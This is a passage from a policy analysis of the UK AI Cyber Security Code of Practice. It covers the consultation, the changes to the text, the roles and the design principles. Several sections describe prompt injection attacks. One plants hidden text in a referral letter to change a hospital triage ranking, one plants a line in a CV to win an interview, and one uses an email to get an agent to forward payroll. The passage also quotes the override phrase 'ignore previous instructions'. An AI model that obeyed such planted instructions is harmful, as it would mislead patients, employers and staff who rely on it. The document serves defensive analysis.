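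The government had more evidence when it regulated connected devices, including the Mirai attack and an estimate of yearly losses. For AI, DSIT had proof that many kinds of attack were possible and some evidence that businesses were unprepared. That is enough to justify a voluntary code built largely on established security practice, particularly as designing protection into a system is cheaper than adding it later, but it would be weak grounds for fining companies that failed to adopt a particular defence.

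### The Lancaster review

DSIT later asked Lancaster University to look for gaps in the research. Edward Austin, Tessa Wilkie and Nick Race reviewed more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. The team could cover so many because it used data-driven techniques to extract the main themes, whereas the Belfast researchers had analysed a much smaller selection in full.

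The review identified five areas that need more work:

- ways to verify the integrity of the data that AI systems use, including training data
- the security of the infrastructure beneath generative AI and AI agents
- the risks that end-users face, or create, when they rely on false or malicious outputs
- the origins of third-party models and how their developers trained them
- the safe disposal of models at the end of their life

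The Code already gives organisations duties on several of these subjects, most clearly disposal. Disposal now has its own principle, although the NCSC guidelines have no stage for it and neither the risk assessment nor the Belfast study treated it as a separate phase. It can be harder than deleting a file, because a developer may also have to consider backup copies, versions that customers have adapted, and personal data that the model has memorised.

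Lancaster University also reports significant gaps in research on AI agents, though its reviewers expect more studies as agents become more common. Research on open-source AI is similarly scarce. For DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026 and found only 43 that met its criteria.

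## The 2024 call for views and what it changed

DSIT published a draft of the Code on 15 May 2024, together with the research it had commissioned, and asked for comments by 10 July. The government later extended the deadline to 9 August.

### The draft and the two-part plan

The draft had 12 principles and 73 provisions, of which 43 contained a "shall", 29 only a "should", and one described an option ("could"). DSIT planned to revise this text, publish it as a voluntary code and then submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It hoped to submit it in September 2024, a few weeks after the consultation closed. When the final Code came out in January 2025, DSIT still described the submission as a next step.

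DSIT wanted a standard as well as a code so that security companies and certification firms would have something to test products against. Developers could then compete on security, but only if customers asked about it, and DSIT's survey of businesses gave little sign that customers did.

### The alternatives in Annex E

Annex E of the consultation lists seven other measures that DSIT had considered. DSIT judged them against seven criteria, including cost, likely effectiveness, consistency with other countries' approaches and effect on innovation.

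| Measure | DSIT's reason for not choosing it |
|---|---|
| Regulation based on the draft's requirements | The government needed fuller evidence and international agreement first, but kept the option open |
| A certification scheme for AI companies | Industry should lead any scheme, and countries should first agree on the requirements |
| A security statement that developers complete for customers | It would burden companies, might expose them to legal liability and would not necessarily improve security more than a code |
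| More guidance for developers | The NCSC had already published guidelines, and a code could set out specific actions for the whole supply chain |
| More guidance for businesses | The NCSC had already produced a good deal, though DSIT asked whether businesses needed more |
| Guidance for consumers | Consumers should not carry the main burden of keeping themselves safe |
| An awareness campaign | A code would achieve more, because users would have less to do once the market had adopted it |

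DSIT's case against immediate regulation is consistent with the limited evidence it had on attacks and losses. Its reason for rejecting an awareness campaign is weaker, because it depends on companies adopting a voluntary code. The liability argument against security statements could also be an argument for them, since a company that might be sued over a false statement has good reason to check it. DSIT later included a milder version of the idea in the Code. Under provision 8.1, Developers should make their design documentation available to System Operators.

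### Who replied and what they said

DSIT received 123 replies, 68% of them from organisations, according to its *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Of the individuals who replied, 44% were cyber security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only 7%, or about five organisations, were in the rest of Europe, although DSIT was planning to take the text to a European standards body.

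| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the two-part plan? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you agree with the four roles? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Does the draft give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Is any principle or provision missing? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would your organisation face financial or other effects? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
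| Do you agree with the analysis in Annex E? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |

Support for individual principles ranged from 83% for securing the supply chain to 90% for raising staff awareness. No more than 9% of respondents opposed any of them.

These percentages cover only the people and organisations that chose to reply, not a random sample, so they do not show that 80% of British businesses or AI developers supported the plan. The questionnaire asked organisations how large they were and whether they developed AI, but DSIT did not break down the answers by either. Readers cannot tell whether the companies with the most to do under the Code supported or opposed it.

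DSIT also counted each reply once, whether it came from one person or a trade body with many members. For example, techUK (2024), which represents technology companies, reported that most of the members who contributed to its reply saw no need for a new national code, but DSIT's totals counted that reply as a single response.

Respondents could also answer "yes" while seriously disagreeing with the proposal. The totals count BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, as a supporter because it answered "yes" to the two-part plan. But *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (Penketh, 2024) shows that BCS recommended a code with mandatory breach reporting instead of a voluntary code.

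About 100 replies are more useful for finding faults in a draft than for measuring support. If one data protection specialist points out that a term already has another meaning in law, the point is just as valid if nobody else makes it.

DSIT learned little about cost from the replies. Of the roughly 40 organisations that expected financial or other effects, 35 gave further details, but very few supplied data. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), for example, mentioned staff time, outside advisers and costs that suppliers might pass on, but gave no figures. DSIT answered that the harm from a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security. That may well be true of basic measures, but DSIT had no reliable figure for either the harm or the cost.

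### The objections and the government's replies

About 13 respondents opposed the two-part plan. Some thought a new standard was unnecessary, and others wanted compulsory requirements immediately. Only 32 respondents, including supporters, explained their answers, and DSIT acknowledges that the themes it identified come from a small number of replies.

DSIT told those who saw no need for another standard that it would keep working with other standards bodies and with American and European partners. It had answered the objection more directly in the draft, arguing that existing work on AI standards paid little attention to basic security. Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards specialist on the BCS panel, agreed, telling Penketh that machine-learning models had no accepted security baseline like the one for a Windows server.

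The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) broadly supported a global standard but wanted a framework that could draw on several standards instead of a code tied to one. It objected that the draft did not distinguish advanced AI from basic AI, or critical systems from consumer apps. DSIT kept a single set of provisions for all of them. The IET also asked how the roles would apply to autonomous farm machinery, where the End-user might be the driver or the operator, a question the final definitions do not settle.

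Steve Sands, who chairs the BCS information security group, favoured compulsory rules because he predicted that a substantial part of the market would ignore anything voluntary. DSIT replied that, given the scale of support for its approach, it would concentrate on a global standard. That support does not answer Sands's objection, because the consultation never asked respondents to choose between a voluntary code and a compulsory one, and BCS had supported the plan while asking for compulsion. DSIT's earlier point that it needed more evidence was a better reason to wait. The government promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems, but these would not cover the many other Developers the Code applies to.

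Several respondents were confused by the number of codes. DSIT was also consulting on its *Code of Practice for Software Vendors*, with the same deadline, so a company selling AI software had two drafts to study. The Local Government Association (LGA), replying jointly with the public-sector technology bodies iNetwork and Socitm, responded to each draft separately and asked DSIT to read the two responses together.

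DSIT hoped that AI companies would compete on security, but the LGA warned that councils might not benefit because large companies dominate the local government market. A council with few suppliers to choose from cannot easily reject one that ignores the Code. DSIT's response mentions work with colleagues on procurement but does not discuss dominant suppliers.

Respondents most often asked for more detail on how to apply the provisions. DSIT commissioned the technology company Kainos to write an implementation guide and kept most of the extra detail out of the Code.

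### How the text changed

The final Code has one more principle than the draft but one fewer provision, 72 instead of 73. Requirements increased from 43 to 49, or from 59% of the provisions to 68%, even though DSIT repeatedly said it made cuts to avoid being too prescriptive. The largest increase was in the supply chain principle, from three requirements to six, although it had the least support and some respondents had called it too burdensome.

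| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Review the content at least every six months (shall) | Review it regularly (shall) |
| Resistance to attack | No general requirement | Systems withstand adversarial attacks (shall) |
| Public training data | Check that it will not compromise security (shall) | Record where it came from, how it was obtained and how the model uses it (shall) |
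| Red teaming | Include it or other adversarial testing in evaluations (should) | Not mentioned |
| Cryptographic hashes | Record them in the documentation (should) | Release them to other stakeholders (shall) |
| Restoring a system after an attack | Be able to return to a known good state (shall) | Be able to return to a known good state (should) |
| Disposal of data and models | No principle | Principle 13, with two requirements |

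The change on public training data replaced a check with a record of the data's sources. DSIT explains that developers can use this record to find out later whether a reported attack affected their data. The record does not stop an attack, but provision 5.4.1 still requires checks on data and inputs.

Provision 2.2, the new requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, is among the most demanding in the Code. DSIT attributes the provision's wording to "a few stakeholders".

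#### Roles

Many respondents objected to the term "data controller", because UK data protection law already uses it for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. DSIT changed it to "Data Custodian" after consulting the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. It also widened "Developer" to include anyone who adapts a model, and added "Affected Entities" for people and technologies outside the other roles. BCS had asked for a similar role representing society at large. ACCA wanted the roles to include firms that check AI systems independently, but DSIT did not add them.

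DSIT's only substantive change to the definition of "End-user" was to delete a sentence saying that End-users did not have to implement the Code, though DSIT says it brought the definition closer to those used abroad. Provision 5.4 now includes End-users among those who "shall protect sensitive data", so an employee who uses a chatbot at work has at least one duty under the final text.

#### Human responsibility

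Principle 4 changed more than any other. Its title went from "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks" to "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". DSIT found that some respondents had misunderstood the original principle's purpose, while others thought its requirements were too demanding.

The draft required non-AI safeguards around a model's outputs and suggested trained human oversight as one option. For example, a bank could have used a fixed rule to block any payment above a certain amount, whatever its AI assistant proposed. The final principle focuses on human oversight and drops the general requirement for non-AI safeguards. This is a loss, because a fixed limit still works when the person overseeing the system is tired or too trusting.

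#### Testing and hashes

In red teaming, testers attack a system as a real adversary would. Respondents told DSIT that the draft's testing provisions were too detailed and that there was no internationally agreed framework for red teaming. DSIT removed the term and instead required System Operators to test systems before deployment, with support from Developers. It recommended that both use independent security testers. An organisation can therefore meet the testing requirements without anyone attempting a realistic attack, although it would then struggle to show that its system satisfied provision 2.2.

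A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The draft listed hashes among the items Developers should include in their documentation. Respondents pointed out that hashes are useful only if other people can check the files they receive against them, so DSIT required Developers to release the hashes.

#### From Developers to System Operators

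Several duties moved from the companies that build AI to those that deploy it. In the draft, Developers had to explain to End-users how their data might be used and be able to justify using any poorly documented component. Both duties now belong to System Operators. ACCA had warned that responsibilities could fall between the two groups, and giving each duty to one group reduces that risk. It also makes sense for the company that deals with End-users to inform them.

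The change is harder to defend for poorly documented components. Suppose a company builds a product on an open-source model of unknown origin and sells it to a hospital. The company must still assess the risk, but provision 7.2 requires the hospital to justify the choice of model, which the hospital probably knows less about. This fits poorly with DSIT's policy of making those who develop technology responsible for security.

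#### Disposal

Half of the 100 respondents who answered the question thought something was missing from the draft. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, which DSIT rejected as outside the Code's scope. DSIT did accept a principle on the end of a system's life, though fewer than 15% of those who answered had raised the subject. It also wanted to align the Code with other international work, particularly the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle, which can include this stage.

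### Errors in the government's account

Asked whether the draft was sufficiently detailed, 45% of respondents said "yes", the most common answer. DSIT calls this "a majority", which would be correct, at about 58%, only if it left out those who answered "don't know". All of the roughly 48 respondents who said "yes" appear to have added comments, and the most common theme was a need for more detail, including sub-provisions. DSIT nevertheless cited the level of support as a reason not to add any.

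DSIT's figures on Annex E are also inconsistent. It reports that 28 respondents who disagreed with the annex explained why, but if 20% of the 98 respondents disagreed, that is only about 20 people.

Some of the provision numbers in DSIT's account are also wrong. DSIT says that the draft's provision 3.5, on applying controls to identified risks, became provision 3.4 and changed from "should" to "shall". The wording did change, but the provision is now 3.1.3. The published 3.4 concerns continuous monitoring and is still a "should". DSIT also places the new duties on documenting training data at 7.3 and 7.3.1, but they are at 8.2 and 8.2.1 in the Code. DSIT may have written its account from an earlier version of the text.

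Changes that DSIT leaves out could mislead a company more seriously. The draft required Developers to check that the system had the controls specified by whoever was responsible for the data. DSIT describes the new version, provision 4.4, as if it had added to this duty, but the provision is now only a recommendation. Provision 12.1, on logging, changed from a recommendation to a requirement. DSIT doesn't mention this, and says it "slightly amended" the provision to clear up confusion about "inputs and outputs". System Operators now "shall" log system and user actions, but the text no longer refers to logging everything that goes into and comes out of a model. Investigators would need that record to find the hidden instruction after an indirect prompt injection attack.

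## The January 2025 code: who must do what

The final Code assigns duties by role rather than by type of company. An organisation may hold several roles at once, and it has to work out which ones it holds before it can tell which of the 72 provisions apply to it.

### The five groups

DSIT defines a Developer as any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. Because adapting counts, a company or hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on their own data) is a Developer.

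A System Operator is any business or organisation responsible for embedding or deploying an AI model and system in its infrastructure. The term also covers contractors who do this for other organisations. ETSI added responsibility for ongoing maintenance, so its definition also includes a contractor that maintains a system someone else installed.

A Data Custodian is anyone who controls the permissions and integrity of the data that a model or system needs to function, or who sets the policies for using and managing that data. One system may have several Data Custodians.

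An End-user is an employee or a UK consumer who uses an AI system for any purpose. ETSI dropped the word "UK" because its standard is for use in any country.

DSIT defines Affected Entities as people and technologies, such as apps, that are "not directly affected" by AI or by decisions that rely on it. They need not interact with the AI system.

DSIT also gives examples of common types of organisation and the roles they are likely to hold.

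| Organisation | Likely position under the Code |
|---|---|
| Software vendor that offers AI services to customers | Developer |
| Software vendor that uses other companies' AI in its own infrastructure | System Operator |
| Software vendor that builds AI and runs it in its own infrastructure | Developer and System Operator |
| Organisation that builds an AI system for its own use | Developer |
| Organisation that uses only third-party AI components | System Operator |
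| Seller of models or components that neither develops nor deploys them | Probably out of scope |

One of these examples does not fit the definitions. DSIT lists an organisation that builds a system only for its own use as just a Developer, but under its definition, an organisation that creates a model and deploys it internally is also a System Operator. If a bank that built its own fraud detector were only a Developer, it would not have to log what the system and its users do, because that requirement (provision 12.1) applies only to System Operators. The definition is the safer guide, since the examples give only likely roles.

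DSIT refers pure resellers to its software and governance codes instead of the AI Code. A reseller can still be the intermediary between the company that built a model and the company that runs it, but the AI Code does not require it to pass on security warnings. ETSI left the examples out of its standard, so readers of the standard have to work from the definitions.

### How strong the duties are

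The proportion of requirements ("shall") to recommendations ("should") varies widely between principles.

| Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" | With only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Secure design | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
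| 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Testing | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Updates | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

All six supply chain provisions contain a requirement, but only one of the five provisions on human responsibility (principle 4) does, provision 4.3. It applies only where an organisation uses human oversight to control a risk, so principle 4 requires nothing of an organisation that lets its AI system act without any human check.

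The number of requirements does not show how demanding they are. Provision 2.2 requires systems to withstand attack, which may be impossible to guarantee. Provision 6.1 requires organisations to evaluate their access controls and identify suitable measures, but does not expressly require them to adopt those measures. Provision 3.1.3 allows System Operators to consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls.

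Four of the 49 provisions also contain a recommendation. Under provision 2.7, for example, a company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the Code. A company can therefore meet every requirement even if its external providers don't follow the Code.

Short summaries can hide these distinctions. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, tells Developers and System Operators to have independent testers test systems before release or deployment. The Code requires the testing but only recommends that the testers be independent. The briefing also tells Developers to log changes to system prompts and make the log accessible. The Code recommends keeping the log and says only that Developers "may" share it.

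### Which role carries the duties

The code assigns nearly all its duties to Developers and System Operators, with almost the same number for each. Many provisions apply to more than one role, so the rows below overlap.

| Role | Provisions with a "shall" for this role | Of these, for this role alone | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| System Operator | 32 | 9 | 11 |
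| Data Custodian | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| End-user | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Affected Entity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No particular role | 6 | – | 3 |

The figure for Developers includes provision 3.2, which implies their duty without stating it, but excludes provision 9.2, under which they only support the System Operator's testing. Most of the provisions not assigned to a particular role apply to "organisations" in general and concern staff training.

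Developers and System Operators share 23 requirements. In four of these, each has its own task. For instance, the Developer provides a security update and the System Operator delivers it to End-users. In the other 19, both have the same task, such as writing an incident plan. This may duplicate some work, but both companies will have a plan. Work is more likely to be missed under provisions 2.1 and 4.3, which apply to Developers "and/or" System Operators, because each company could assume that the other is doing it. They would have to agree in their contract who is responsible.

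DSIT introduces most principles with a line naming the roles to which they primarily apply, but these lines don't reliably show which principles give Data Custodians something to do. The line for principle 7 includes them, although none of its provisions gives them a task. The line for principle 2 omits them, although provision 2.5 contains the only requirement for Data Custodians alone, which is to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. ETSI kept both lines unchanged.

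### An example: a triage assistant in a hospital

Suppose an AI laboratory releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A software firm fine-tunes it into an assistant that sorts patients by urgency. A hospital runs the assistant on rented cloud servers and lets it read each patient's history and referral letters from the hospital's records. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from Kainos, uses similar cases, including a hospital chatbot and a company that trains an open-access model further.

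The laboratory is a Developer because it created the model. It is probably also the Data Custodian for the training data it holds. The software firm is a Developer because it adapted the model. If it installs the assistant for the hospital under contract, it is also a System Operator.

The hospital is a System Operator and the Data Custodian for its patient records. If it later retrained the assistant on those records, it would also become a Developer and take on the ten requirements that apply only to Developers. One of these is to keep non-public training data inside dedicated development environments. A hospital IT department might not realise that retraining a product it had bought would have this effect.

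A cloud company that only rents out servers does not clearly fit any of the five definitions. The Code applies to it indirectly, by recommending that the hospital's contract with the company support compliance. If the company also deployed the model for the hospital, it would be a System Operator.

The nurses who use the assistant are End-users. A patient who types symptoms into it at home is probably an End-user too, as a consumer. A patient who never uses the system is not an End-user, even if a nurse enters their details into it.

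### Following one flaw down the chain

Provision 3.2 covers threats that Developers cannot resolve. Suppose the laboratory finds that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents, and that further training makes this rarer but does not stop it. Somebody could then add invisible text to a referral letter that makes the assistant mark the case as urgent, pushing sicker patients down the queue. The warning should travel as follows:

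1. The laboratory tells System Operators about the threat. It does not know who has downloaded the model, so in practice it publishes a warning alongside it.
2. The software firm sees the warning, finds that fine-tuning has not removed the weakness, and tells the hospital.
3. The hospital works out what an attacker could do with the weakness there. It could check incoming PDFs, a measure that Sotiropoulos suggests for this threat, and require a nurse to approve any change to the queue.
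4. The hospital tells its End-users. Nurses learn that a letter can mislead the assistant and that they should read the original if a ranking looks odd.

The chain is weakest between the laboratory and the software firm. Provision 3.2 requires a warning to System Operators but does not mention other Developers, and neither do the recommendations to share design documents and test findings. DSIT seems to have assumed that one Developer would supply one System Operator. The software firm must assess the risks of any external component it uses, under provision 2.4, so it ought to look for the warning even if nobody sends it. But that assessment will not reveal a flaw that the laboratory discovers later.

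The warning "should" describe the risk, its possible impact and the recommended response in detail, but this is only a recommendation, so a vague sentence about possible manipulation might be enough. The code also sets no deadline for the warning. The duty applies only if the Developer accepts that it cannot resolve the threat, so a company that expects to have a fix in six months could keep quiet until then.

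Requiring full details in every case would be risky, because a description that helps a nurse spot a suspicious letter would also help someone write one, and the hospital cannot control who reads a warning sent to every patient. The detail is only a recommendation, so the hospital can explain the flaw fully to staff and give patients a shorter warning.

The duty in provision 3.2 runs in only one direction, so the hospital would not have to tell the software firm or the laboratory if it discovered the flaw first. Provision 6.4 requires both to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so the hospital would at least know where to send a report.

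### Affected Entities

The definition of Affected Entities is flawed because it covers only those "not directly affected". The assistant's ranking directly affects the patient whose details the nurse enters, since it determines how long the patient waits, so this patient falls outside all five groups. Read literally, the definition would also include people whom the system does not affect at all.

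DSIT almost certainly meant something else. It explained in its consultation response that the term "End-user" had left out technology affected by AI and consumers affected by the creation or use of an AI system. Deloitte reads the definition as covering those "only indirectly affected", which makes more sense but still excludes the patient. ETSI could have corrected the wording but kept it.

The mistake has limited practical effect because the Code offers Affected Entities so little. Only provision 10.3 mentions them, recommending that Developers and System Operators support them and End-users during and after a security incident. It also recommends agreeing the process in contracts with End-users, which would not help a patient without such a contract. A sensible hospital would help everyone whose place in the queue had changed, regardless of the definition.

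### End-users and their one duty

DSIT created the End-user group because other roles are expected to inform and protect its members. Provision 5.4 also requires End-users to protect sensitive data, which doesn't fit that purpose well. The provision's examples are training and test data, which most End-users never see.

Sotiropoulos lists encryption, access controls and monitoring as ways to meet provision 5.4, but these are all jobs for whoever runs the system. His advice that organisations should warn people not to upload classified internal documents to a chatbot is closer to something an End-user could act on. A nurse could likewise keep her password private and avoid pasting patient records into other tools.

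An employer can put such rules into its staff policies and enforce them. It has much less control over consumers, who are unlikely to have heard of the Code and have not agreed to follow it. The reasonable reading is that an organisation following the Code should make it easy for users to protect data and not blame them when they fail.

### Public data with no willing custodian

The definition of Data Custodian allows for data from public databases, but does not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose the laboratory trained its model partly on posts from a public medical forum. The forum's owner controls who can edit the posts and so has some control over their integrity, but may not know that the laboratory copied them. The laboratory controls only its own copy. If an attacker planted false posts before the laboratory collected the data, the forum was the only place where anyone could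 have blocked the posts.

It is practical to treat the laboratory as custodian of its copy. Little would change, because as a Developer it already has to check the data and record where it came from. But a separate custodian is there partly so that someone outside the development team asks whether a use of data is appropriate. Sotiropoulos advises a small team building an open-access model to decide which of its members is the Data Custodian. That fills the role, though the person who approves the data may also need it to finish the model. For a larger company that sells access to a language model, he recommends a review board with legal and data protection experts.

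### Open-source Developers

Many of the Code's provisions assume that a Developer knows its customers, but Developers of open-source models often do not. DSIT does not identify which provisions are less suited to these models, and refers Developers to the implementation guide.

Sotiropoulos gives a partial answer. He treats rate limits on queries as not applicable to open-access models, because people run downloaded models on their own machines, where the Developer can't limit their queries. For other duties, he has the Developer publish information instead of contacting users directly. The Developer can announce updates in the project's changelog and on a mailing list, post a summary of its test results in community forums, and publish hashes wherever people download the model.

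Published warnings reach only those who look for them. A hospital supplier that downloaded the model two years ago and never joined the mailing list would miss a warning about a new flaw. The Developer cannot update that copy either, but the Code allows for this by requiring security patches only "where possible".

The guide also does not separate exceptions based on openness from those based on size. Sotiropoulos's example of an organisation releasing an open-access model is a small team throughout, and he excuses it from adopting a formal risk management framework because of its size. A large company that gives its models away therefore gets little guidance on which exceptions it can use. It has no obvious reason to skip the risk framework, but like a small team, it cannot limit queries to copies it does not host.

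A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and uploads it is a Developer with the same requirements as a large laboratory, including a tested incident plan and a recovery plan. The exclusion for academics does not exempt hobbyists. Few of them are likely to comply, so a company that wants to use such a model should assume its Developer has not.

### How the roles compare with legal ones

The Code's roles have no legal force, but an organisation that holds one may also hold a legal role. ETSI added a link between the Code's roles and those in the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. According to ETSI, Developers can be providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service. System Operators can be deployers, and can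 also be providers if they change the system.

Data protection law has a different pair of roles: the controller, who makes decisions about personal data, and the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the hospital in the example were in Ireland, where the AI Act applies, the roles would probably be as follows.

| Party | Role in the ETSI standard | EU AI Act | Data protection law, for patient records |
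|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Developer | Provider of the model | None, if it never receives the records |
| Software firm | Developer | Provider of the assistant | Processor, if it handles records for the hospital |
| Hospital | System Operator and Data Custodian | Deployer | Controller |
| Cloud company renting out servers | None clearly | Probably none | Processor |

The Code's categories match the Act's less closely elsewhere. A company becomes a Developer under the Code as soon as it creates or adapts a model, but it becomes a provider under the Act only when it supplies the result or puts it into service. A company that hires someone else to build an assistant and sells it under its own name can be a provider under the Act, but it might count under the Code as a seller that neither develops nor deploys, and so fall outside the Code's scope.

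A Data Custodian also differs from a controller. A controller's duties concern personal data, while a Data Custodian may look after data that identifies nobody, such as records of machine faults or share prices. An individual database manager at the hospital could be a Data Custodian, but the hospital would remain the controller. If the software firm used patient records to improve the product it sells to other hospitals, it would probably become a controller for that purpose, with legal duties to the patients, while remaining a Developer under the Code.

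## Principles 1 to 4: designing a secure AI system

The first four principles make up the Code's "secure design" phase. They contain 26 of the 72 provisions, and 18 of those 26 use "shall". Most of the 26 concern decisions that an organisation makes before it has a working system.

Neither the Code nor the guide that Sotiropoulos wrote for it explains how to prove compliance. He left that to standards bodies and the certification industry. The last column of the table therefore lists evidence that the wording of the provisions implies.

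| Principle | Main requirements | Main recommendations | Evidence an organisation could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | AI security training suited to each job, with regular updates | Send updates through several channels | Course material for each job, revision dates, attendance records |
| 2. Secure design | Assess the risks before building, withstand attacks, keep an audit trail, check components and suppliers, limit permissions | Encourage staff to report risks, use suppliers that follow the Code | The assessment, design documents, test results, a list of permissions with reasons |
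| 3. Threats and risks | Analyse threats, repeat the work when settings change, manage the risks of unneeded functions | Cover AI-specific attacks, get assurance from outside parties, monitor continuously | A dated threat model, a list of disabled functions, a record of accepted risks |
| 4. Human responsibility | Support human oversight with technical measures, if oversight is a control | Make outputs easy to assess, tell users about prohibited uses | Review screens, override controls, tests of whether reviewers catch errors |

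### Staff awareness

Principle 1 addresses attacks that succeed because staff do not know they are possible. A clerk who has learned to distrust links may still give a stranger's document to an assistant that can read company files. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in December 2025 that even many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection. They assume it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and so may expect a complete fix that does not exist.

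DSIT requires training tailored to people's roles, so showing all staff the same annual video would not be enough. Organisations must also train "developers" in secure coding for AI. The lower-case "d" suggests that the word means programmers, whoever employs them, so a hospital with its own software team would have to train that team.

The training needs "regular" review, which Sotiropoulos interprets as anything from continuous to yearly, depending on risk. A substantial new threat is also a reason to update it. In 2026, *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, advised organisations to cover AI agents in their training, using situations staff might meet in their daily work.

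### Deciding whether to build

Under provision 2.1, an organisation considering an AI system must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and how it would reduce them. A Data Custodian who works for the Developer must take part in discussions about what data the system needs. The provision is meant to stop a company from choosing AI first and discovering the risks after signing a contract.

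The provision does not require anyone to consider a solution without AI. Six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, went further in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advising organisations to consider the full range of options for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

Provision 2.3 requires an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell which model and prompts were in use when something went wrong.

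### Can a system withstand prompt injection?

Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to design and build AI systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, so prompt injection counts as one.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C explains that this attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

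Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritise their instructions, marking outside text as data, or scanning that text for signs of an attack. Microsoft found that marking outside text as data makes injection harder. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is much weaker, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. David C advises buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection.

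Official advice in 2026 was no more optimistic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. In August the NCSC warned that attackers may bypass the safeguards built into models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC had a part in both of these and in David C's argument, so the three are not independent. David C also argues from how language models work and gives no success rates for attacks. Still, the NCSC is the government's technical authority and does not believe that a complete defence exists, and the "shall" in provision 2.2 has to be read with that in mind.

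DSIT cannot have meant the provision to be taken literally, because the Code covers generative AI and provision 3.4 accepts that extra risk will remain. A literal reading would rule out any language model that reads text from strangers. But the requirement would achieve very little if installing a filter were enough to show that a system was "designed" to withstand attacks.

A more sensible reading of provision 2.2 relies on the fact that it applies to systems, not models. A model may obey a hidden instruction without causing harm if the ordinary software around it blocks the result. On this reading, designers would assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, list what the attacker could then do, and prevent whatever the organisation cannot accept. David C recommends much the same approach, using fixed rules in conventional code to limit what the system can do. DSIT dropped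 a general requirement for non-AI safeguards after the 2024 consultation, and this reading would restore much of it. But neither DSIT nor ETSI has endorsed the reading, so an assessor could accept far less.

Limiting the system's actions also helps less when the output can do harm directly. A tool that scores CVs can do damage without access to email or files, because one wrong score can lose somebody a job. The employer then has to rely on a person to check the scores. David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too high. That conclusion belongs in the assessment under provision 2.1.

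The rest of provision 2.2 is easier to meet. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that organisations be able to return to an earlier version. A hospital could show that its nurses can sort patients by hand when the assistant fails.

### Least privilege for AI agents

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Provision 2.6 applies this principle to AI by requiring Developers and System Operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, and to assess the risk of those permissions.

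An agent that reads an accounts clerk's incoming email, saves invoices and drafts replies needs permission to read the clerk's mailbox, add files to the invoice folder and create drafts. It does not need to open the payroll folder, delete files or send anything. If it has only the permissions it needs, a hidden instruction in an email to forward the payroll to an outsider would fail, because the agent could not open the payroll folder or send email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give two examples of excessive access, an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings.

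Now suppose the company wants the agent to send replies without the clerk. The agent would need permission to read confidential emails, read messages from strangers and write to outside addresses. Each permission is necessary for the job, so the agent could satisfy the first half of provision 2.6. But together the permissions would let an attacker extract the clerk's correspondence.

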